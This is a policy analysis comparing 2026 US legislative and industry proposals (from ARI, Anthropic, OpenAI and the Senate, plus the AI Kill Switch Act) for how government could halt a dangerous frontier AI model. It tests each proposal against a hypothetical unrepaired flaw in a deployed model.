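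Commerce's letter to Anthropic arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. ARI's rule would have given the department until the same time on 15 June to go to court. Anthropic's technical staff met officials that day. By Anthropic's account, the government had given it only verbal evidence until then. To keep Fable offline, the department would have had to put something in writing by the deadline.

A court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. If ARI uses the phrase that way, the government would have a much easier case to make than under Anthropic's draft. ARI does not specify a deadline for the ruling. A week might be too short for a technical dispute, and a dangerous model could then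 go back online only because the judge was slow. A limit of two months would give the company little more protection than the FRONTIER Act does.

ARI expects officials to rarely need emergency orders, because ordinary standards would deal with most problems. The regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them regularly, but could never lower the level of safety they require. Each framework would have to state when the developer must stop developing or deploying a model. Further development or deployment would halt during any dispute over whether a repair was good enough. That would give the developer a strong reason to settle quickly. It would also give examiners a lot of power, since even a mistaken objection could stop a release. The law would therefore need a deadline for resolving disputes.

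### Keeping government examiners in practice

The blueprint also provides a backstop for private assessors, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. At first, government staff would do all the examinations, because ARI thinks there is no healthy market for private assessors (IVOs) yet. Some of the work could later move to private firms in three phases:

| Phase | Who examines a developer in each area of risk |
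|---|---|
| 1 | The government |
| 2 | The government and a private assessor chosen by the developer |
| 3 | Two private assessors, one chosen by the developer and one by the government |

An area such as hacking would move to the next phase only when the regulator certified that it had enough qualified assessors. Even in the third phase, the government would do some of the examinations in every area. The government would also always judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, and private firms would check only whether the developer followed it.

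Suppose there are six developers and five areas of risk, which makes 30 developer-area pairs to examine in each cycle. If the government examines six of those pairs itself, its staff stay familiar with current models. When a private assessor that covers hacking for two developers loses its accreditation, government examiners who have recently done the same work can take over. Without that practice, the government might have the legal right to step in but no staff able to do the work. The government can also compare its results with those of private assessors and notice if one keeps finding fewer problems.

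This would cost more than relying on private firms alone, and ARI says Congress would have to provide dedicated funding and special hiring powers. The blueprint would reduce some of the conflicts of interest in private assessment. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no assessor could earn too large a share of its revenue from one developer, and assessors would rotate. Assessors would also lose any protection from lawsuits once the government relied mainly on their work, whereas the FRONTIER Act would permanently protect its assessors from most lawsuits.

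### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing group, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

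If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. A deadline is reasonable, because an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a release indefinitely. But under this one, a developer would lose nothing from a slow evaluation, and Congress could weaken the safety check by cutting CAISI's budget. A fairer rule might allow CAISI one short extension if early tests had found a serious problem.

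Publishing the findings could still have some effect. A developer might not want to tell customers that it had ignored a government warning, and the blueprint does not protect it from lawsuits if the warning proved correct. OpenAI also wants enforceable consequences for companies that fail to meet their safety obligations, but does not specify them. Like Anthropic's draft, the blueprint would override state laws on frontier safety, so a state could not add the missing power to halt a model.

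### The Senate bill

Senators have discussed a stronger power than OpenAI proposes, but they have not agreed on one. John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They are revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill might give developers a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they had done so and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. They wanted that part of the bill to override some state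 laws, but had not decided how much power the government would have.

Anthropic may have been one obstacle. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a Punchbowl report, says the company objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. The report is second-hand, but the objection would fit Anthropic's draft bill.

On 16 September, ARI (2026), Encode and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that the senators lacked bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

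The negotiators do not appear to have published a text since then. In November Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats will control the Senate by then, so Klobuchar should have more bargaining power. But as of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain, or on whether it should override state rules. Trump said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools.

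### A flaw left open for 30 days

These proposals differ in who can halt a model, when a judge gets involved, and what happens if an official or judge fails to decide in time.

| Proposal | Who can halt a model | What must be true | When a judge is involved | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | a listed incident has occurred | afterwards, if the company asks | the order stays in force |
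| Anthropic's draft | a federal judge, at Commerce's request | a catastrophe is imminent | before the halt | the model stays online |
| ARI's blueprint | named senior officials | severe harm is present or imminent | within 72 hours of the halt, if the government asks | the order lapses |
| OpenAI's blueprint | nobody but the developer | no trigger | no role in a halt | the developer may release the model |
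| Senate bill | undecided | undecided | probably before or soon after | undecided |

A less urgent case shows how much these proposals leave out. Suppose an independent evaluator reports on 1 March that a model gives effective help with attacks on water utilities, and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. The developer accepts the finding but puts off the $40 million repair until after it launches its next model in May. On 31 March the flaw is still there. No known attack has used it, and there is no sign that anyone is planning one. Assume that every proposal covers the developer.

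Homeland Security could not issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, because no covered incident has occurred. The Act would require the developer to have a working switch, but nobody could make the developer use it.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could ask a judge to halt the model, but it would probably lose because the draft requires an imminent risk. A significant risk is not necessarily imminent, and Commerce would have no evidence of a planned attack. The evaluator might not have to report the flaw to Commerce within 72 hours, since that duty also depends on imminence. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, although Commerce would at least have received the assessor's opinion by day 30.

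Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI might have found the flaw before release and recommended a fix. The developer would have had to publish a response, which could have been a promise to fix the flaw in May. The developer might eventually have faced a penalty for inadequate safeguards, but CAISI could not have made it act sooner.

The Senate's duty of care looks more useful. The Commerce Secretary could ask the developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, which would be hard after a month's delay without even a temporary filter. The Secretary's options after that depend on wording that the senators have not agreed on. The talks about courts concerned blocking a model's release, but this model is already on sale.

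Like Anthropic's, ARI's emergency order would probably fail because the harm is not imminent. Its ordinary standards could work, but only if the regulator had already written one with a deadline. If that standard required developers to repair or restrict a flaw like this one within 10 days, the developer would have been in breach since 11 March and would face penalties. If the developer claimed that a cheap filter was enough and the examiners disagreed, it might have to postpone the May launch until someone settled the dispute.

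Anthropic's June framework would also let the agency act. The evaluator's finding of a significant risk would count as a violation, so the agency could seek a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the flaw. That would counter the developer's reason for delay, because it would be unlikely to risk the $300 million it expects from the May launch to avoid a $40 million repair. But if lawmakers made the agency go to court for the ban, it might have to file in early April and hope for a ruling before the launch, because the framework suggests fast-track lawsuits only for imminent risks.
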